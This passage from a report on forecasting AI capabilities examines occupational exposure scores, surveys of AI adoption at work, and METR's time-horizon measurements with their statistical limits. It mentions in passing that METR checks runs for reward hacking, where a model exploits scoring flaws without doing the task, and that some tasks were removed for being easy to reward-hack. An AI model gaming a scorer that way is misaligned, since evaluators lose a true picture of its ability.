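Even if raters agreed on every label, exposure scores would still depend on how much credit E2 tasks get. Mouchel and colleagues had seven models re-rate O*NET's tasks for a 2026 system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software, and adjusted the results to fit observed use of Claude. Their index shows fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when E2 tasks get half credit, but more when they get none.

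For example, suppose new raters rescore the ten-task occupation. They move one task from E2 to E1 because the necessary software now comes with the model, and two from E2 to E0 because they doubt that software would help. The occupation then has three E1 tasks, one E2 task and six E0 tasks.

| Credit for E2 tasks | 2023 ratings | New ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Half | 0.4 | 0.35 |
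| Full | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The new ratings are higher than the old ones if the credit is below one third and lower if it is above. Two analysts using the same ratings could therefore disagree about whether exposure rose or fell.

Mouchel and colleagues think no data can settle how much credit to give tasks that need software not yet built. That is right for an index of present exposure, but in a forecast for a specific date, part of the choice depends on whether the software will exist by then, which is a question of fact. For dangerous capabilities there is a case for full credit, since a skilled attacker could secretly build the missing software. Half credit is harder to defend for that purpose, because it treats a tool that someone could finish next week the same as one that is years away.

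### Scores from 2023 in the research of 2026

Researchers still regularly use the 2023 ratings. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) relies on them throughout, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) uses GPT-4's β ratings as its main measure of exposure to language models. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) traced the ratings through studies by universities, companies and governments, and found that these studies often omitted the limitations Eloundou and colleagues had listed.

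A fixed score is reasonable for some research. An economist studying what happened to the jobs that looked exposed in early 2023 needs a score from that time. But a fixed score can't show how fast AI is improving, which forecasters need to know to predict how far AI capabilities will reach.

The age of the ratings can bias scores in either direction. Under the 2023 instructions, summarizing documents of more than 2,000 words and looking up recent facts counted as requiring extra software. Current models can do both without it, so the β scores for such tasks are too low. Other scores may be too high because raters in 2023 imagined software that nobody has built. A forecaster therefore can't update the scores by adding the same amount to each.

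### Proposed repairs

One fix is to give raters evidence. In May, Mouchel and colleagues showed that a model's labels depend partly on chance. Without evidence, more than 20% of labels changed when they altered only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Fewer than 1.6% changed when the model also received relevant news articles, research abstracts and facts about the workplace. Stable labels can still be wrong, and the November paper found that this added context mostly shifted the level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. News coverage can also be promotional, is sparse for many occupations, and doesn't help with models that developers keep internal, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

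Using several models as raters reduces the dependence on any one of them. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averages ratings from eight models, and Yin and colleagues recommend that studies report results from more than one. The spread in the results is a useful measure of uncertainty, but the average is less useful because the midpoint between 14% and 51% isn't necessarily closer to the truth than either end. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes.

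Regular re-estimation addresses the dating problem most directly. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index so that anyone can compare two editions task by task. Putka and colleagues recommend that O*NET develop a set of up to 16 regularly updated indices. Some would cover parts of a job that never appear on a task list, such as helping an organization run smoothly. They argue that AI will probably affect this work less, so scores built only on tasks may overstate AI's effect on whole jobs.

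A new edition often comes with new raters. If mean exposure rises from 30% to 40% after a change of model, some or all of the rise could be because the new model tends to give higher scores. Researchers could separate the effect of the new model from that of the new edition by having the old and new models both rate both editions, as long as the old model remains available. Models with downloadable weights are better for this, because a company can withdraw the others.

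None of these repairs tests AI on the tasks themselves.

### Work that O*NET does not list

Improving the ratings cannot make up for work missing from O*NET's list. O*NET covers only lawful paid jobs, so it omits unpaid work, and no exposure score directly covers breaking into a power company's network or making a nerve agent for an attack. Lund and colleagues point out that O*NET has no separate category even for the workers who label the data that AI systems learn from.

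A forecaster could instead use the scores of related legal occupations, such as microbiologists for biological weapons or security analysts for cyberattacks. But different scores can rate the same occupation differently, as they do for microbiologists. The 2023 instructions also describe a worker with average expertise in the job, while Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with only basic technical backgrounds. AI might save a trained microbiologist little time but still help a beginner past a step that would otherwise have stopped them, or it might halve the microbiologist's paperwork without bringing the beginner any closer to a weapon.

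Averaging also hides which tasks AI can help with. In an ordinary job, help with six tasks out of ten is useful even if the other four stay the same. But an attack that requires all ten steps may fail at a single step AI cannot help with. If the attacker can already do nine of the steps, help with the tenth may be enough.

Unlike the other dangerous capabilities, AI research is something people do as a lawful job. O*NET lists computer and information research scientists, and one of their tasks, applying theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology, is the example of E1 in the table of classes above. Under the instructions, a central part of research therefore already had the highest possible rating in 2023, when no model could carry out a research project alone, so later progress could not have raised that rating.

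## Whether exposure scores predicted who uses AI

The main exposure scores date from 2023 or earlier, when few people used AI at work. Enough people now use it for researchers to compare the scores with actual adoption. This comparison is a fair test of how well the scores predict adoption, but only an indirect test of how well they measure what AI can do.

### How many people use AI at work

In May 2026, 45% of US workers aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). In a Gallup poll from the second quarter, 52% of workers said they used AI in their jobs, but only 15% used it daily (reported in Semafor, *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*, 2026). Another study put weekly use at 28% of employees (reported in Chalfant, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, 2026).

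Surveys of firms can give much lower figures than surveys of workers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared several surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of the year, while 41% of workers were using generative AI in November. A count of firms gives a ten-person shop the same weight as a large employer, and some workers use AI even though their employer hasn't decided to adopt it.

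Most use is also light. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports estimates from the survey that Bick and colleagues use. In May, workers spent 6.3% of their total working hours using generative AI and saved time equal to 2.2% of their total working hours.

### A survey of workers and their tasks

Bick and colleagues test the scores most directly. Their data come from four waves of an online survey between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 people in each. They weighted the answers to match official statistics on age, education, income, occupation and other characteristics.

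Respondents typed in their job title, and software matched it to an occupation. They then saw the ten most important work activities for that occupation, according to O*NET. They ticked the ones they did, 4.7 on average, and marked those for which they regularly used generative AI. Adoption rates by occupation were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.8 between waves.

The survey can miss use that people don't notice, such as writing suggestions inside another program, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. An online panel might also attract people who are comfortable with computers, but the survey's estimates of ChatGPT use are close to those from a survey that sampled people by home address.

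### How well the scores ranked occupations

The six scores they tested differed widely in how well they matched adoption.

| Score | What it rests on | Correlation with adoption | Variation between occupations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities a job requires | 0.73 | 52.9% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | Task ratings, full credit for tasks that need extra software | 0.70 | 49.6% |
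| Eloundou and colleagues, β | The same ratings, half credit | 0.63 | 40.2% |
| Webb | AI patents | 0.48 | 22.8% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | The same ratings, no credit | 0.21 | 4.5% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suitability for machine learning | 0.08 | 0.6% |

The best scores explain about half of the variation in AI use between occupations. They predict the broad pattern, with adoption highest in computing, business and management and lowest among cleaners, painters and animal caretakers. The weakest score dates from 2018, years before chatbots were widely used, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated how well work suited machine learning in general.

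The three scores from Eloundou and colleagues rank in the same order when the researchers compare tasks instead of occupations, with correlations of 0.26, 0.58 and 0.66.

### Why the scores predict little about individual workers

The same scores explain only 8% to 9% of the variation between individual workers. Most of this drop would happen even with a perfect score for occupations. Suppose two occupations are the same size, and 70% of workers use AI in one and 20% in the other. A score that separates the two would explain all of the variation between occupations but only about a quarter of the variation between workers, because it gives every worker in an occupation the same value.

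In the survey, workers' exact occupations explain about 18% of the variation in whether they use AI, which is the most any occupational score could explain. The ζ score and the score from Felten and colleagues explain slightly less than half as much.

Bick and colleagues use a simple model to explain why people in the same job differ. A worker i uses AI for a task t if the gain exceeds the cost of adopting it:

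g_t > μ_t + ξ_i + ε_it

Here g is the productivity gain, the only term that exposure scores estimate. The cost has three parts. μ is the same for everyone who does the task and could come from a rule against sharing patient data. ξ is specific to the worker, who may lack computer skills or dislike the tools. ε covers anything else that affects that worker on that task.

For example, suppose clerks in two offices draft letters and have the same exposure score. AI would double their productivity, a gain of 1, and each clerk adopts it if that gain exceeds the cost of adopting it. In the first office, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.25, so 80% of clerks adopt AI. The second office handles confidential records, which adds 0.75 to every clerk's cost. Costs there run from 0.75 to 2, so only 20% adopt it.

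Whether a worker uses AI for a task seems to depend a great deal on the worker. The task explains 11% of the variation in use. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to only 13%, but adding the worker's identity raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work, while others with similar work hardly use it.

Part of the reason may be that people learn from using AI. Among current users, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than those who had not. People were also more likely to use AI for a given task if it was popular for their other tasks. The researchers estimate that a rise of ten percentage points in a worker's use of AI for other tasks raises use for the remaining one by five to seven points. If people do learn this way, adoption can keep growing for years even if the models stop improving. A forecaster who took rising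 use as a sign of rising capability would then be wrong, and could make the same mistake with revenue.

European data also suggest that obstacles to adoption affect who uses AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analyzed face-to-face interviews from 2024 with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Overall, 12% used generative AI for work, but national figures ranged from under 3% to about 25%. Exposure strongly predicted use. The link was stronger for workers with degrees, those whose jobs involved more abstract work, and those with a say in workplace decisions. It was also stronger in countries where more workers regularly used computers. An accountant has the same exposure score in every country, so the scores can explain national differences in use only through differences in the mix of jobs.

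### Where the scores missed

Bick and colleagues fitted a line relating adoption to the ζ score, then looked for the occupations whose adoption rates were furthest from it. The "predicted" rates below come from that line, so they depend partly on the survey itself, and nobody forecast them in 2023.

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% | −46 |
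| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% | −44 |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% | −31 |
| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% | +28 |
| Computer and information research scientists | 55% | 87% | +32 |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% | +41 |

The researchers think clerical workers use AI less than predicted because of compliance rules, confidential data and standardized procedures, and perhaps because they have weaker technical skills or less to gain. This explanation fits the tasks with large shortfalls, which include prescribing medical treatments, ordering medical tests and checking documents for compliance. Many of the occupations that use AI more than predicted give workers more freedom in how they do their jobs.

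These explanations are plausible, but the survey doesn't measure the costs, so almost any gap could be attributed to them afterward. Some gaps may also be due to chance. The analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and in a sample that small a true rate of 60% could easily come out at 50% or 70%. The result for construction equipment operators is surprising enough that it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from it.

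The gap for security analysts is partly due to the method. None of the occupations with the largest misses has a predicted rate above 61%, so a job in which 85% of people use AI will look like a miss even if its score is very high. The ζ score correctly ranked security analysts near the top.

Low use doesn't show that an exposure score overstated what AI can do. Massenkoff and McCrory never observed Claude doing drug refills, for example, but it may still be able to. Medical secretaries may avoid AI because of privacy rules, which a criminal would ignore.

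### Why the World Bank found the scores "remarkably accurate"

The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* was more favorable, calling exposure indices "remarkably accurate" predictors of adoption. It found very few occupations with high exposure but low use, or the reverse. Managers were one exception, with high exposure but relatively little use of AI. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, however, 80% of chief executives used generative AI, 27 percentage points more than the ζ score predicted.

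The two studies used different kinds of data. The World Bank used one week of Claude conversations from November 2025, which Anthropic had sorted by O*NET task, and assigned those tasks to occupations. Software that sorts conversations uses their text, usually without information about the user's job. If a chief executive asks for help with a strategy memo, the software may classify the conversation as editing, which then counts toward occupations whose task lists include editing.

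Bick and colleagues found signs that this happens often. In OpenAI's data, 15% of ChatGPT messages fall under editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Directing an organization's operations was the largest category in the survey, at 4.1% of AI use, but it accounted for 0.2% or less in the logs of all three companies they examined. Managers' low use in the World Bank's data may therefore be mostly a classification error, though "managers" is a much broader group than chief executives.

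The method may also make the scores look more accurate than they are. Both the exposure scores and the sorting of conversations rely on O*NET's descriptions of work. A task that O*NET describes as writing or computing will tend to get a high exposure score, and it will also be matched to conversations from people in many other jobs. Some of the agreement would then come from the wording of the task list.

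Chat logs from different AI products don't match each other well either. Bick and colleagues compared how AI use was divided among 332 kinds of task in the survey and in logs from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. No two sources had a correlation above 0.4. The survey's correlation was 0.34 with Claude, 0.11 with ChatGPT and 0.10 with Copilot, and the correlation between Claude and Copilot was 0.08. The sources match better on how tasks rank by use, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.69. Much of the difference between sources comes from a few very large categories, such as editing.

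Even if chat logs were perfectly sorted by task, they would not measure adoption rates. The number of chats about a task depends on how common the task is, what share of the people who do it use AI, and how many chats each use takes. Suppose one task makes up 10% of all work, a fifth of it is done with AI, and each use takes one chat. Another makes up 2% of work, half of it is done with AI, and each use takes ten chats. The second task involves half as much AI-assisted work but produces five times as many chats.

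The survey is the better evidence on who uses AI because it starts from the worker's occupation and includes people who don't use AI. Based on the survey, the exposure scores are useful predictors but far from remarkably accurate.

### Exposure and unemployment

The scores have a weaker record at predicting job losses. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) used monthly records of unemployment benefits from every US state between 2010 and 2020. It defined an occupation's unemployment risk as the number of benefit recipients from that occupation divided by the total of those recipients and the people employed in it. Individual exposure scores predicted this risk poorly. On average, one score explained only 11% of the variation in another, so studies that used different scores often measured different things.

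A combination of several scores did much better, explaining 18 percentage points more of the variation than education, skills, region and season alone. However, the data end in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so the scores must have reflected the effects of older technology or other differences between occupations. This result is therefore no evidence that they predict job losses from generative AI.

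*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* extends this approach to October 2025. Unemployment risk in the most exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November, and then leveled off. The change followed interest rates closely. AI exposure adds almost nothing once the analysis includes interest rates, though it appears to have had a large effect after ChatGPT's release if they are left out. Graduates from 2021 onward also entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, a gap that likewise opened before ChatGPT.

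This is good evidence that something other than ChatGPT started the decline, but it doesn't rule out a later effect from ChatGPT. Benefit records miss graduates who have never had a job and people who moved to lower-paid work. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk in computing jobs rose after ChatGPT's release.

Other studies mostly found similar results. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025) found that unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of US workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by more among the least exposed fifth. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), the paper that introduced observed exposure, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but some signs that firms had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed jobs.

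Lund and colleagues describe a contrary result based on scores that account for newer models. Highly exposed occupations had lower employment and higher unemployment in late 2024 and early 2025 than two years earlier. But that comparison starts in late 2022, after the decline had begun, so it can't separate the effects of AI from those of earlier causes.

### The record of Frey and Osborne

The best-known forecast of this kind first appeared in 2013, almost a decade before ChatGPT. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They put about 47% of US jobs at high risk, meaning a probability above 70%. They expected three bottlenecks to protect the rest: perceiving and handling objects, creative intelligence and social intelligence.

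*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, checked the estimates against employment from 2019 to 2024. It looked at 70 occupations from the top and bottom of a separate ranking that Microsoft researchers based on Copilot use.

| Risk according to Frey and Osborne | Occupations | Average change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
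| High | 36 | −3% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% |
| Low | 16 | +8% |

Low-risk occupations did best, as Frey and Osborne's estimates would suggest. The high-risk group contained both the largest fall, 51% for telemarketers, and the largest rise, 131% for models. The averages weight every occupation equally, regardless of size, and without models the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as for moderate risk. The period also includes the pandemic, and the 70 occupations came from the two ends of another ranking, so they are not a representative sample.

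The forecast was less accurate about what machines would be able to do. Frey and Osborne gave writers a 4% chance of automation, and editors and mathematicians about 5%. All three are now among the occupations where Copilot's users get the most help. Broady and colleagues conclude that generative AI has overcome the creative bottleneck, citing an experiment in which people found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human jokes. Yet employment grew by 4% for writers over the period and fell by only 1% for editors.

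Frey and Osborne were roughly right about jobs in these two occupations through 2024, even though they were wrong about the technology. A forecaster who checked only the employment figures would have concluded that creativity was still a bottleneck for automation. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities often rest on similar judgments about which steps will be hard for AI, and employment data are a poor way to check those judgments.

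### Rankings without dates

Exposure scores rank occupations fairly well by how many of their workers will use AI, but they do not predict when those workers will use it. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were estimating what could be automated "over some unspecified number of years", as Frank and colleagues note. The 2023 ratings have no time scale either. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the share of US workers using generative AI rose from 41% to 45%, while the 2023 scores stayed the same. The scores would have fit equally well if half as many workers had used AI, or if adoption had come ten years later, as long as the ranking of occupations was the same.

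The difference between the three scores from Eloundou and colleagues is harder to interpret. All three use the same ratings, and the more credit a score gives to tasks that need extra software, the better it predicts adoption. This could mean that forecasters should assume developers will build whatever tools are easy to imagine, since developers have now built many of them.

There is reason for caution, because the score from Felten and colleagues did best and it gives no credit for software that nobody has built. It may do well simply because it separates desk work from manual work. The ζ score also separates them, whereas α gives zero to both repairing a product and a desk task that needs a little extra software.

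The α ratings are also less reliable. The correlation between human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22 for α, compared with 0.65 for ζ. Unreliable ratings weaken any correlation with adoption. A standard correction, which divides by the square root of the agreement between raters, raises the task-level correlation from 0.26 to about 0.54 for α and from 0.66 to about 0.82 for ζ. The correction is rough and probably raises the α correlation too much, because adoption was measured for broader groups of tasks, over which some rating errors average out. A sizable gap still remains, so unreliable ratings are unlikely to explain all of the difference between α and ζ.

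Assuming that better tools would be built was probably a sound way to rank occupations a few years ahead, but it might have been a poor way to predict use in mid-2023, when much of the software did not exist. Researchers could test this by taking the tasks that needed extra software in 2023 and comparing adoption between those for which developers have since released it and those for which they haven't. If adoption is high only where the software has been released, forecasters should estimate when each tool will arrive instead of treating every imagined tool as already available.

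## Task length: how time horizons are measured and what they mean

Unlike exposure scores, which rank occupations, time horizons have dates attached, because researchers run each model on tasks that people have also done and plot the results against the model's release date. The measure comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR had noticed that AI agents often fail more because they cannot string together a long series of actions than because they lack the skill for any single step. If so, the time a task takes a person should predict whether a model can finish it, and on METR's tasks it is a strong predictor.

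### Timing people, then running models

METR used one set of 228 tasks for most of 2026. It contains 66 very short software tasks, 157 longer ones from a collection called HCAST, and five research problems from another called RE-Bench. Nearly all involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score every answer.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by the Berkeley statisticians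 Nguyen and Fithian (2026). For 29% of tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead.

METR then connects a model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its actions, and runs it six to eight times on each task. Each run has a time limit and a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write. Staff check that the budget was large enough and look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

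Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of human time:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The fit gives two numbers for each model. One is h, the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The other is the slope β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

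80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Two models with the same two-hour horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability:

| Success rate | Task length with slope 1 | Task length with slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 20% | 8 hours | 20 hours |

The lower slope is realistic. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

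The right row depends on how the model will be used. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs the 99% row, which METR does not report because measuring it would take many more very short tasks. An attacker who can try repeatedly and needs only one success may care more about the 20% row.

The 80% horizon adds less information than it seems to. METR (2026) cautioned in January that because the curve has only two parameters, its top and bottom cannot be fitted separately, so a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

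### What a horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do two hours of anyone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, so its times are those of someone new to the project, such as a new hire or freelancer. An employee who knows the code might finish the same task much faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

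METR doesn't count a task as long if it splits into independent pieces. It treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ widely. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in the first version of the measure. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

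Retrying helps less when a model consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others. If every task were a coin toss, five attempts would produce at least one success on 97% of tasks. If a third of the tasks always succeeded, a third always failed and the rest were coin tosses, the average success rate would still be 50%, but five attempts would produce at least one success on only about 66% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian analyzed data from 26 models and found the same pattern. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

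### Four stages of the instrument

METR's first version, in March 2025, had 170 tasks. It showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019.

Version 1.1 followed in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mainly because some were confusing, badly scored or easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also moved to new testing software, which had a small effect on the results.

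| Model | First version, minutes (confidence interval) | Version 1.1, minutes (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 release | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to carry over the first version's estimates for the three oldest models.

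Within weeks, AI models had nearly exhausted the new suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early March METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally. But the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

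On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, so few were long enough to show where a stronger model would start to fail.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced METR's longer tasks on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. On the rest, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information,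 as cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

A 40-hour week is more than three times METR's March estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon, but it is well within that estimate's confidence interval. METR could not have distinguished the two levels with any confidence using the old suite.

### How far off could a horizon be?

In March 2026, METR published a review of the errors in its estimates, after correcting a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter.

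| Source of error | Possible effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Including tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them, similar for most models |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

The shape of the fitted curve can give a better model a shorter 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon.

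A few tasks can also change the measured horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from about 12 hours to about 7 when the public tasks are excluded, mostly because of RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 never solved. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at this kind of optimization problem.

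Most of these corrections would lower the 50% horizon, and several would raise the 80% horizon. METR found that reasonable alternatives mostly gave estimates within the published confidence intervals. This is only limited reassurance, because the intervals can be wide, with one running from 5 to 66 hours.

### Is every tenfold increase the same size?

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two rises are equally hard to achieve. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a flexible curve, fitted it to all 26 models at once, and let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

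The flexible curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3, so raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did, on all 12 measures the two statisticians tried.

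This criticism is sound for the horizons of GPT-4-era models but much weaker for those of recent models, where the old and new curves almost coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

METR's own estimates offer another check. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes under version 1.1, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had one of 320 minutes. That is more than a fivefold increase in nine months, or a doubling about every 3.7 months. Both horizons are above the flat stretch, so an easy climb through it cannot explain the increase. The comparison rests on two models with wide intervals, but it suggests that the recent fast growth is not a product of the flat stretch.

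Nguyen and Fithian also estimated an ability score for each model without converting its results into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track a real increase in ability on its tasks, even where the labels in minutes are misleading.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly to any claim about the size of an improvement, arguing that no scale of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where each step is the same amount hotter. The flat stretch shows that minutes of human time aren't such a scale. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect the straight line to hold for tasks longer than a day. The curve could flatten again, so that horizons rise sharply with little real progress, or it could steepen, so that a steadily improving model appears to stall. The longer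 tasks of November 2026 extend the scale into this range.

### Why growth rates hold up better than levels

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined a different weakness. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from a few people or from a guess. When the reanalysis accounted for this uncertainty, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times.

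If every human time is 2.3 times too long, a 12-hour horizon should be 5.2 hours and a 1-hour horizon should be 26 minutes. The longer one is still 12 times the shorter, so the doubling time doesn't change.

An error that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 1 hour to 12 hours in a year, which means they double every 3.3 months. If the 1-hour figure is right but the longest tasks take people half as long as METR estimates, horizons rise only to 6 hours and double every 4.6 months.

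Errors of this kind probably exist, and they don't all go in the same direction. METR expects that its time estimates for most of its longest tasks are too high, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. But the standard method ignores people who tried a task and failed, who would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for them raised horizons by 28% to 47% in the reanalysis. ErnestScribbler also points out that if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. This can't be checked with the public data.

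A time horizon is better evidence of how fast AI is improving at this kind of task than of how long a task it can do today. Even the rate describes only past progress. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data equally well, but the curves disagreed strongly about the future, so any date forecast from the trend depends heavily on which curve is used.

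### When tasks are long enough to split

Better statistics can't solve one problem with very long horizons, which is that most projects that take many months may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully divide a one-hour debugging task, but a month-long project often goes faster when a team shares it.

If that were entirely true, an AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some copies would plan and assign the work, and others would carry it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to see the whole might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a task takes a large team instead of one person.

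An agent's success depends on how precisely a task is specified as well as on its length. By early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, even though the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. Both programs have unusually exact specifications. A software engineer's review on emptysqua.re, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, similarly argues that the most important question about a month-long task is whether the answer can be checked automatically.

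### Horizons outside software

METR has also used existing benchmarks to estimate horizons in other domains. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects that horizons across all economically valuable tasks would range over several orders of magnitude. With a gap of three orders of magnitude, a model could have a horizon of 10 hours in one field and 36 seconds in another.

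The agreement between the trends is weaker support than it appears. A critic of METR's chart argues in Transformer that the other benchmarks share its faults: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of these benchmarks. The objection is fair, because errors shared by every benchmark won't cancel out.

The choice of benchmarks may also favor fields where AI is improving fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a recent speedup on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

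A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and in some fields that link is weak or absent. Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR tried its method on questions about videos, the time people needed had little relation to the difficulty for AI. They add that Mertens and colleagues found only a weak link in their thousands of worker evaluations of ordinary text-based tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for models. A logistic curve fitted to such data would produce a horizon that is almost useless for predicting which projects a model could finish.

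### Messy tasks and human graders

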